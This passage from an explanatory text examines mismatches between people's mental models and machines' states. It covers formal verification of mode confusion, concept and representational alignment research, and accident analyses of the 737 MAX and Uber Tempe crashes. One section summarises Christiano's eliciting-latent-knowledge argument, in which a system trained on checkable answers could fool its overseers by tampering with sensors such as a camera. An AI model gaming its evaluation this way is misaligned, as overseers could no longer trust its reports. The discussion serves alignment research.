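The earlier example of cruise control on a wet road is easy to write as two small state machines. When the car aquaplanes, or loses its grip on water, the driver should neither brake nor accelerate. In Vanderhaegen and Carsten's version, he can switch the cruise control off with a button as well as with the brake. His working model here leaves out the rule that the cruise control accelerates when the car falls below its set speed, which a driver might overlook when the car suddenly loses grip.

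| Input | Cruise control | Driver's working model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "on" at the chosen speed | off → holding speed | driving by pedal → speed held for him |
| Car aquaplanes and slows | holding speed → accelerating | speed held for him → coasting |
| Driver presses "off" | accelerating → off | coasting → coasting |
| Driver brakes | accelerating → off | coasting → forbidden |

The cruise control has no state for aquaplaning, so water affects it only through the drop in speed. The driver's model and the machine's agree if they match on whether the engine is working to speed the car up.

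At the start, the cruise control is off and the driver is using the pedals. He presses "on", and in both models the car holds its speed. Then the car runs into water and slows down. The driver keeps his feet off the pedals and expects the car to coast, but the cruise control is accelerating. After these two inputs the models disagree, which is an error state.

Suppose instead that the driver remembers how the cruise control responds to a fall in speed. His model now includes the acceleration, so the search finds no disagreement. But leaving the cruise control on still breaks his rule against accelerating, and switching it off with the brake breaks his rule against braking. To find this problem, an analyst also has to check whether every reachable state leaves the driver an action that his own rules permit. Here the "off" button is such an action, but the ten drivers whom Vanderhaegen consulted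 thought that the brake pedal would come more naturally in an emergency. Teaching the driver how the system works would close the gap, but a cruise control that cut out when the wheels lost their grip would protect him better.

Vanderhaegen's program uses a simpler method, selecting the rules that match a list of current events and goals and looking for clashes only among those. This requires no states, but somebody has to supply the right list. Vanderhaegen gave the program aquaplaning, the wish to switch off and a fall in speed all at once. A state search instead works out which events can follow one another, provided the analyst included water among the inputs. An analyst could easily overlook water if the user manual says not to use the system in rain, but Vanderhaegen points out that water can lie under a bridge when it isn't raining.

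### Conflicts as deadlocks

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, developed a variant that records what the pilot does and makes no assumption about the pilot's mental model. They focus mainly on conflicts of knowledge, in which two agents have compatible goals but different information. For example, two agents may both want an aircraft at 5,000 feet, but one believes it is at 4,000 and climbs, while the other believes it is at 6,000 and descends.

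Pizziol and colleagues use a *Petri net*, a diagram of conditions and events. Each circle represents a condition, and a token in the circle means that the condition holds. An event can take effect only when all the circles leading into it contain tokens, and it then moves tokens to the circles that follow. If an event can no longer take effect, that part of the net is in *deadlock*, which they treat as the sign of a conflict.

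They redrew the MD-88 incident in this form. Reaching the target altitude puts the autopilot into altitude hold only if capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active. After the captain turned the wheel, neither condition's circle had a token, so when the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, the event had no effect and the autopilot's side of the net was stuck.

Their other case happened by chance in July 2011, during a test of an unmanned helicopter called Ressac at the French aerospace laboratory Onera. Ressac was to fly to three waypoints, alpha, beta and gamma. On the way to alpha it began to rain, so a safety pilot took control with a switch whose position the software could not detect. While bringing the helicopter in to land, he happened to fly it over alpha, and the software moved on to the next leg of the plan. When the rain stopped, he handed control back and Ressac headed for beta.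 The operators expected it to go to alpha, thought it had failed and began to panic. About a dozen other team members were present, and nobody understood what the helicopter was doing.

In the Petri net for this flight, the software's token is on the second leg and the crew's is on the first. A program that analyses the net would not flag this mismatch, because the net doesn't record that the two should match, and Pizziol and colleagues think it hardly possible to list every such inconsistency in advance. But the program can detect from the net's structure alone that the crew's side is also stuck. The message that should have advanced their procedure arrived while the helicopter was under manual control, when it could have no effect, and it will not be sent again.

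Pizziol and colleagues derive a general pattern from these cases, the *hidden transition*, in which one agent changes something and the other cannot see the change. A designer can remove the first agent's right to make the change alone or have the system inform the other agent. The second remedy is less certain to work when the other agent is a person, who may miss or misread the message. Pizziol and colleagues represent this possibility by giving the person's side uncertain tokens.

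Doing without a mental model has disadvantages. The crew's side of the Ressac net is the official procedure, so the net still assumes something about what the crew expects. A conflict can also exist without a deadlock. If mode confusion explains the Strasbourg crash, the autopilot was working normally in the wrong mode. Pizziol and colleagues also built both nets from incidents they already understood, so the two cases can't show how often a search of a new design would raise false alarms.

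### Whose model to test

Analysts cannot observe an operator's mental model directly. They can interview or observe individual operators, but the resulting models will include personal quirks. They can also take a model from training material, but it may not describe any particular person. Rushby accepts a model from training material because he is looking for designs that invite mistakes. If a machine violates an expectation that a sensible pilot could hold, the design deserves attention whether or not a particular pilot holds it. If the search finds no violations, analysts know only that the machine meets the expectations of the one hypothetical pilot they modeled.

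Operators of the same machine can hold different rules. Vanderhaegen asked his ten drivers about accelerating with the cruise control's plus button. Eight accepted this as a rule, and two considered it dangerous. An analyst would therefore need to test at least two driver models, and ten volunteers are too few to show how many others exist.

Rushby cites a suggestion by Javaux and Polson that operators unconsciously simplify their models by dropping the parts they seldom use. He proposes simplifying the model from the training material in the same way and searching again for mismatches, since the result may be closer to what real operators believe. He also suggests testing a pilot's model of the A320 against the A340 to find out what a conversion course should emphasise.

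According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), people are much harder to model than machines. Engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, but a model of a person has to account for psychological, neurological and social influences that are difficult to formalise. Workload, trust and boredom affect performance but are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Rushby acknowledges that his method cannot find problems caused by excessive demands on attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

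Wang and Pinto describe *cognitive architectures*, computer programs that simulate human thought. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a method that uses such a program as a simulated operator, learns a finite state machine from it, and uses that model to build a strategy for sharing control between a person and an automated system. The method then runs a joint simulation to look for counterexamples and uses them to correct both the operator model and the strategy. This makes the operator model less dependent on an analyst's guess, but any resulting guarantee applies to the simulated operator. The learned model may misrepresent how people behave under pressure if the cognitive architecture does.

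### Too many states, or no list of them

Rushby's examples had between 7 and 14 states. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number, so thirty of them allow more than a billion combinations even before the analyst adds a mental model. Rushby reports that programs routinely examine tens of millions of states one by one, and often far more with symbolic methods, which handle many states together. Quantities such as altitude are still difficult to handle because they can take so many values.

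The usual remedy is to leave detail out of the model. Rushby replaced altitude with two events, getting near the target and arriving at it, and his model allows an aircraft to arrive before it gets near. This looseness can produce false alarms, which an analyst must remove by adding detail. But Rushby checked properties that require something bad never to happen, and for these, if a loose model has no faults, a stricter version has none either. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) addresses the same trade-off by combining exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation over time.

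Language models can now do some of the work of writing formal models. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), they write models for a model checker called PAT, and a repair loop uses counterexamples to correct the formal models until they meet all the specified requirements. The strongest individual language model still produced models that failed to compile in 25 per cent of cases. The repair loop is useful for designing something new, but risky when the aim is to find a gap in an existing machine. If the requirements express what the operator expects, the loop could remove the disagreement that the analyst is looking for. The analyst would then have to check the repaired model against the actual machine.

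Learned systems present a more basic difficulty. Engineers write the list of modes for a conventional autopilot, but a neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training, which aren't sorted into modes. Researchers can try to infer a state machine by giving the network inputs, recording its outputs and building a small model that reproduces them. They then look for inputs on which the model and the network differ, and revise the model. Without further guarantees, the model is reliable only for the behaviour they have tested.

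Inferring a state machine is harder still for a system that accepts any sentence as an instruction. The analyst has no short list of inputs to try, and the system may respond differently when given the same sentence twice. Even if the analyst could list the system's states, the operator might not recognise the distinctions between them, so it also matters whether the operator and the system divide up the situation in the same way.

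## When the person and the machine use different concepts

People and machines can use the same word for different things. In a well-known example, an image classifier trained on photographs to apply the label "wolf" had learned to recognise the snow in the background. It would still have given the right answer if tested on more photographs of wolves in snow. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites this case and argues that AI researchers have concentrated on whether machines share people's values without first asking whether they share people's concepts.

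*Concept alignment* is agreement between a person and a machine on the concepts they use to describe a situation. They can lack it even when they share the same values. For example, a young child who has no concept of volume believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult could both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about whether the two glasses hold equal amounts.

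A person and a machine can use the same words and still mean different things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and each meaning fits everything the linguist can observe. In practice, people understand each other because their experiences are similar. Rane and colleagues think people have much less reason to assume a shared meaning with an AI system, which hasn't had the same experiences.

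### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Different concepts cause a particular problem for machines designed to infer what someone wants by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead observes behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. This is more useful than copying the behaviour because the estimate also applies in new situations. For example, a program that has inferred from someone's meals at home that he dislikes spinach can predict that he will avoid it in a restaurant.

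Inferring what people want from their actions requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best or nearly the best action available, given how the world really works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who doesn't know what a bike lane is and waits in one to cross the road. Under the usual assumption, a machine would wrongly infer that he wants to be hit by a bicycle.

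The formal version treats a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a *transition function* T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. An observer who has seen a path ζ estimates the reward function with Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side multiplies how likely the path would be if the person had reward function R by how plausible R was beforehand. It also assumes that the person planned with the true transition function T. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. People often plan with a simplified picture of the task, called a *construal*, so the observer should estimate the person's transition function T̃ along with the reward function:

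P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice is looking for coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the second formula changes. Suppose an observer watches three of Alice's trips. On the first two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, in another neighbourhood, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes to the bakery. Assume that she chooses the place she prefers nine times in ten when both seem reachable, and always goes to the restaurant when the bakery seems closed off. The table gives the probability of each trip under each combination of preference and knowledge.

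| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

A standard observer considers only the rows in which Alice knows what the observer knows. Those rows give 0.081 for the restaurant and 0.009 for the bakery, so the observer is 90 per cent sure, wrongly, that Alice prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely adds the two bakery rows, divides by the total of 1.090, and is 83 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

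The improvement depends on the observer seeing a trip like the third and giving enough initial weight to the possibility that Alice doesn't know about the building, and it may not do either. Without the third trip, the joint observer would assign only a 36 per cent probability to Alice preferring the bakery, because someone who thinks the bakery is closed off goes to the restaurant whatever she prefers. If the observer initially assigns only a 1 per cent chance to Alice not knowing about the building, the probability that she prefers the bakery is just 18 per cent even after all three trips.

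Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. They compare two learners that infer a reward function and then act on it in the real task, one that models the person's construal and one that doesn't. The difference in their total reward is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future steps count, and R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The last factor, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures the greatest disagreement between the true transition function and the person's. The possible loss therefore grows with the largest reward, the weight given to future steps, and the size of this disagreement.

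The formula is much less useful for estimating the size of the loss. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so two learners' totals can never differ by more than 20. But Alice is completely wrong about what would happen if she tried the door, which makes the last factor 2 and the formula's limit 180. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, but it cannot be tight for a mismatch as large as hers.

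### The maze experiment

To test whether the problem arises in practice, Rane and colleagues built three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Three-by-three blocks of squares stood in the way, but walkers could pass through some of the squares, called notches, which were a lighter blue. The researchers simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferring pink or yellow and understanding notches or not, and recorded each walker's path through all three mazes. The hard case was the walker that preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and reached the pink goal in only one maze. For this walker, the standard method returned yellow as the preferred goal with high confidence, while the joint method correctly returned pink.

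They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. Almost all of them (98 or 99 per cent) judged the preference correctly for three of the walkers, and 70 per cent did so in the hard case. Their judgments of preference correlated more closely with the joint method's (0.970) than with the standard method's (0.757).

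The 70 per cent is well above chance and is good evidence that people can reason about what someone else has failed to notice. It is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because the instructions told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. Each correlation is also calculated from only four walkers. The joint method had a short list of construals that included the right one, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like theirs would be inadequate outside the laboratory, where people could overlook any of countless features.

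The experiment also may not be about concepts at all. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building and is merely wrong about one building, while the person in the bike lane may have no concept of a bike lane. The formulas treat both as a false belief about what actions lead to, and they assume that the person and the observer divide the world into the same states. This is reasonable for a grid of squares, but an observer whose categories don't match the person's would first have to translate between them.

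### Translating or predicting

Paul Christiano has considered cases where it is difficult to translate between a person's concepts and an AI system's. He supposes that each has a *world model*, an internal account of what states the world can be in, how they change and what someone would observe in each. The person's model might contain solid objects and trees, while the system's might contain small parts that move continuously and a different classification of plants. To answer "How many trees are in the garden?", the system must translate from its own model to the person's.

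Christiano describes two ways to do this. In the intended one, the machine works out in its own terms what is happening, translates the result into the corresponding human description, and answers from that. In the other, the machine predicts what the person's instruments would show and what a careful person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. Suppose the question is whether there is a cat in a room that the person watches through a camera.

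| What is happening | Answer by translation | Answer by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the room, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| No cat, camera working | No | No |
| No cat, and someone has hacked the camera to show one | No | Yes |

During training, trainers can mark only the answers they can check, and they check them with the camera. While the camera is reliable, both methods get full marks, so the scores don't show which one the machine has learned. If the training data included a case of hacking that the trainers hadn't noticed, they would mark the translated answer wrong.

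If training tends to find the simpler procedure, it might even favour prediction, which is the wrong one. A translation between two very different models could be long and complicated, while prediction needs only a description of how people interpret what they see. Christiano was unsure of this argument, and he didn't claim that human thought works as his setup supposes. If people judge their safety by the answers prediction produces, a system that optimises for good answers could get better ones by interfering with the sensors than by making people safer.

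Christiano looked at several remedies without finding one that clearly worked. One was to require that small changes in the machine's model produce small changes in the human description. A perfect camera hack is very similar to a slightly botched one that a person would notice. Between the two, a predicting machine's answer would jump from "real cat" to "fake cat", while a translating machine's would not. But it is hard to define a small change inside a model that nobody can read. Another remedy was to have AI assistants design better observations until faking them all became harder than translating honestly. He doubted that the observations could keep getting more complicated, as this would require.

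Translation also loses information. If the machine's model contains bacteria and the person's doesn't, the translated answer might be only that a patient is ill and that illness is unpredictable. Christiano came to think this was the lesser problem, because events that people cannot describe do damage only through consequences they can describe. A later report on *eliciting latent knowledge* superseded his post on these problems. Latent knowledge is information that a system's internal model contains but its answers may not reveal.

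### Measuring how similar two representations are

Researchers can't directly compare a machine's concepts with a person's to see how far they differ. A neural network represents an image as a long list of numbers, and nobody can read a person's representation at all. Researchers usually compare patterns of similarity instead, as psychologists do with two people. They compare a person's judgments of how similar items are with how close the network's lists of numbers are for each pair of items.

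In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that one widely used type of vision model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images shared similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

| Pair | Person's score | Model's score | Person's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
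| Lizard and dog | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. With Σd² = 2 and n = 3, ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the person and the model put the pairs in the same order, and −1 that they put them in opposite orders. The measure uses only the order, which is convenient because a person's ratings and a network's numbers are on different scales.

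Other measures give different results for the same scores. In an odd-one-out task, the person would remove the fern and the model would remove the dog, so they disagree completely. A third method uses questions such as "Is a lizard more like a dog than like a fern?" Three items give three such questions, one starting from each item, and the person and the model agree on two of them.

This matters less with many items. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared hundreds of models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* and found that the rank correlation and the three-item questions ordered them almost identically. The choice of items matters more. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, that shape and texture usually go together in natural photographs, so a model that relies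 on texture can look as if it relies on shape, as people do. A similar coincidence would have helped the wolf classifier.

Researchers also have to decide which part of a network to measure, because a single similarity score for the whole system can hide differences within it. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the layer that best matched people was the last one in every convolutional network, an older type of vision model, but often a middle one in a newer type trained on images with captions. *MAME*, which used people's perceptual feedback to compare human vision with vision models, found that the two agreed closely on high-level features of images but disagreed on low-level processing.

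A high score also does not guarantee the same behaviour. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs, which parallels the distinction Oktar and colleagues draw between misalignment and divergence in people.

### Whether human-like representations help

In 2023 it was unclear whether models with more human-like representations performed better, because earlier studies had conflicting results. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used information theory to propose an explanation. In a simple example, Alice teaches Bob about a new object only by answering three-item questions, such as whether it is more like a cup or a bowl. If they represent objects in the same way, Bob can use every answer. If a random half of her answers are wrong from his point of view, he learns nothing. But if nearly all of them are wrong,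 he can reverse them and learn almost as quickly as if they represented objects in the same way. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which learners whose representations are very similar or very dissimilar to the teacher's do well and those in between do badly.

They tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The main test was *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples, and the results followed the predicted U shape. Results on photographs chosen because they fool most models also followed a U. By one measure of similarity, the five most human-like models identified 60 per cent of these photographs correctly, the five nearest the average 10 per cent, and the five least human-like 31 per cent.

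The evidence for the right-hand side of the U is more convincing than the evidence for the left. In the theory, the low point comes when two learners agree on half the questions, but the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average of all the models, which may not be the same point. The BEiT family of models all had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, so they may have done well for reasons unrelated to reversed answers. The pattern was also weaker on pictures of clothing, and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure similarity.

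The Nature paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues is a stronger test because the researchers changed the models instead of comparing ones that already differed. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made among pictures of 1,854 objects. They adjusted a large vision model to match these choices, used it to label ten million new sets of three photographs, and trained other models to reproduce its labels. They then checked the results against new human judgments at several levels of detail, made by 473 people according to the paper's 2024 version.

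The largest improvement was in broad distinctions between very different kinds of things. Before the training, the models agreed with the majority of people on 36 to 57 per cent of these questions, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Afterwards they agreed on 66 to 69 per cent, which was more often than an individual person agreed with the majority of the others (62 per cent). The models now grouped lizards more closely with other animals and less closely with plants. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before the training, or slightly better, which suggests that learning from text hadn't removed the difference between models and people.

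The retrained models also did better at ordinary tasks. When learning categories from a single example each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On the photographs that fool most models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the improvement may have come from the large model that supplied the labels rather than the human judgments, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths had found that training one model on another's outputs tends to make it both more similar to people and better at few-shot learning. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, called the method a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". The experiments measured similarity judgments and image classification, which are better evidence that the models are intuitive than that they are trustworthy.

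### When a different view is useful

Bringing a machine's representations closer to people's does not always help. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where human concepts are of little use and a model should match the relevant physical laws. In Go, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move that the player said no human would have made. People could recognise that the move was good without sharing the program's representation of the board, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

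A machine whose view differs from the operator's can also catch the operator's mistakes. Rane and colleagues describe a driver who starts to change lanes without seeing the car in his blind spot. They warn that an intelligent braking system shouldn't infer that he wants to ram it. But it is equally important that the system's view of the road differs from his, because his doesn't include the car it needs to brake for. Similarly, in the hacked camera example, a machine whose world model exactly matched the person's would also report a cat.

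A machine that uses different concepts from a person's may catch hazards the person misses. If a driver misses one hazard in ten and an independent system also misses one in ten, only one hazard in a hundred gets past both. A system that has learned to see exactly what the driver sees misses the same one in ten, so it adds nothing. Real systems fall between these cases, since a driver and a camera may both fail in fog.

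The similarity studies are badly suited to finding this benefit. An odd-one-out test counts every departure from the majority answer as an error, even when the majority is wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable. Concepts also vary between individuals and cultures, so the majority may differ from the particular operator whose mistakes matter.

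But difference is not valuable in itself. The wolf classifier classified images differently from its users, and it was wrong. The driver's braking system is useful because it has better evidence about the next lane than he does, and because he and its designers agree about what a collision is. He also has to understand its warnings. If the system issued them in its own categories, he would have to translate them when he had the least time to do so, even if they were accurate.

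Rane and colleagues' joint observer shows how a machine can keep its own view and still understand the person's. It keeps both the true map and Alice's, so it can work out that she wants the bakery and has the information to tell her that the building is unlocked. An observer that had adopted her map would understand her trip just as well but could not tell her about the building.

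## How a mismatch leads to an accident

The A320 crew that crashed near Strasbourg may have confused two descent modes, but other A320 crews confused the same modes without crashing. A mismatch causes damage only under certain other conditions, and those conditions determine how dangerous it is.

### Four conditions and their product

Four things have to happen. A person and a machine have a mismatch (M). It affects something that one of them does or fails to do (A). Nobody catches it in time (N). Harm then follows (H). The probability of harm by this route is

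P(M) × P(A | M) × P(N | M, A) × P(H | M, A, N)

where the bar means "given". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions already hold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mismatch arises on one trip in ten, affects an action on one in five of those trips, goes unnoticed one time in ten when it does, and causes harm half the times it goes unnoticed. The probability of harm is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one trip in a thousand. If the mismatch also misleads the person who should catch it, so that it goes unnoticed nine times in ten, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009, which is nine times as high even though the mismatch is no more common.

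This mistake is easy to make in a real risk estimate. An engineer who knows that supervisors miss one problem in ten might use 0.1 for every kind of problem. But if one mismatch in eight also misleads the supervisor, who then misses it nine times in ten, the average chance of missing a mismatch is 7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2. The overall risk is then twice the engineer's estimate, and more than half of it comes from the mismatches that mislead the supervisor.

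Researchers disagree about how often people and machines make the same mistakes. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, list three ways in which human checking fails: the person doesn't notice the machine's mistake, sees a mistake where there isn't one, or has too little time to correct it. They nevertheless think a person's errors and a machine's are unlikely to overlap, because the two perceive the world differently. They cite a breast cancer study which found that combining the two could cut the human error rate by up to 85 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation which assumes it is always clear whose diagnosis to follow. The argument that errors are unlikely to overlap is reasonable when a driver and a laser scanner both monitor the road. It is much weaker if the person learns about the situation through the machine, or has stopped looking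 because the machine usually works.

### Leveson's process models

The product measures how likely an accident is but doesn't explain why the mismatch arose or why nobody could catch it. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who analysed the MD-88 incident with Palmer, offers an account better suited to those questions in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and uses feedback to update its *process model*, which represents the current state of the process and how it can change. Accidents often happen when this model no longer fits the process and the controller does something that would have been safe if the model had been right.

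A controller's model can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or false. The controller may then omit a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. A person who supervises automation needs a model of both the automation and the process it controls. The MD-88's captain knew his altitude and rate of climb but had lost track of whether the autopilot would stop the climb.

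Leveson compares a controller's model with the process itself, so her account also covers errors that a person and a machine share, such as the one about the washed-away bridge. She objects to explaining accidents as chains of events because investigators tend to trace the chain back only as far as the nearest operator. Her criticism is fair if someone treats the four conditions as a complete explanation. It is safer to use them as a checklist and ask her questions about feedback and control at each step.

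### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor is a vane that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the engineer lacked the equipment for the recommended test, used an alternative and did not record the readings.

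MCAS, the software that lowered the nose, operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators thought this left it vulnerable to a false reading. The faulty sensor's readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, so MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

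The first crew to fly with the new sensor landed safely. On the evening flight to Jakarta, the captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, which also stopped MCAS. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. He didn't mention the switches or the stick shaker, a stall warning that had rattled his control column for the whole flight. Maintenance staff treated the problem as a fault in the air-pressure system and returned the aircraft to service.

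The next morning the same aircraft took off as Flight 610. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The faulty sensor also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. So the fault that gave the software false data also gave the pilots misleading evidence about what was wrong, much as in the example where the chance of missing the mismatch is 0.9.

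The pilots treated the problem mainly as one of unreliable airspeed. Within a minute of takeoff, the captain asked for the emergency steps for it, and the first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading that checklist. Under the checklist, they were to compare their airspeeds once the aircraft was steady and distrust readings more than 20 knots apart, but the aircraft was never steady and their readings differed by about 15 knots. Neither the flight manual nor their training covered MCAS. Boeing's design included an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a software error it appeared only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

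The captain kept control for more than five minutes. MCAS pushed the nose down about 20 times, and each time he used the trim switch on his control column to bring the stabiliser back. He then handed over to the first officer without telling him about the repeated trimming. The first officer trimmed only briefly and pulled on the column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover. The captain had been correcting the effects of the mismatch without knowing its cause, so the aircraft was protected only while he was flying.

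Boeing also misjudged how the pilots would respond. It based its hazard rating on the assumption that they would react within about three seconds and trim away any unwanted force. When MCAS first acted, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switch until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew who crashed on 10 March 2019 had more information, because after the first crash Boeing had told pilots to respond to this kind of nose-down trim by using the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019) describes how the crew did this but then could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed because of the force of the air on the tail. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder registered electric trim again, followed by another nose-down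 command from MCAS. The crew had diagnosed at least part of the problem correctly, but the remedy no longer worked in the state the aircraft had reached. Improving an operator's mental model is a poor substitute for fixing the machine if the operator has only seconds to use that knowledge.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it with the column. The comparison makes a false stall reading less likely, and the other two changes limit the damage if one still occurs.

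Several causes of the Lion Air crash were not mismatches between a person and a computer. The sensor was faulty, the previous captain's report was incomplete, and the first officer still had difficulty handling the aircraft after Lion Air had repeatedly retrained him. The pilots coordinated badly. They never declared an emergency, so air traffic controllers gave them eight heading changes while they were trying to work out what was wrong. KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

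### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events that the software recorded.

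| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
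| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. However, each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate her movement across the road from a single position, so it assumed she would do what an object of that class typically does. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and an unknown object would stay where it was. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Even so, the software might have predicted her path if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

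The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay it still did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

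The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She had looked in that direction for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

For most of the approach, neither the operator nor the software had recognized that a pedestrian was crossing the road. Their clearest mismatch was in the last second or so, when the software had detected an emergency but the operator had received no warning. An alert at that point would probably have come too late to prevent the collision. The more important mismatch was between Uber's emergency procedure, which required an operator who was watching the road, and the actual operator, who was not. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge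 of the automated system as a factor, so more training in how it worked would probably not have saved the pedestrian.

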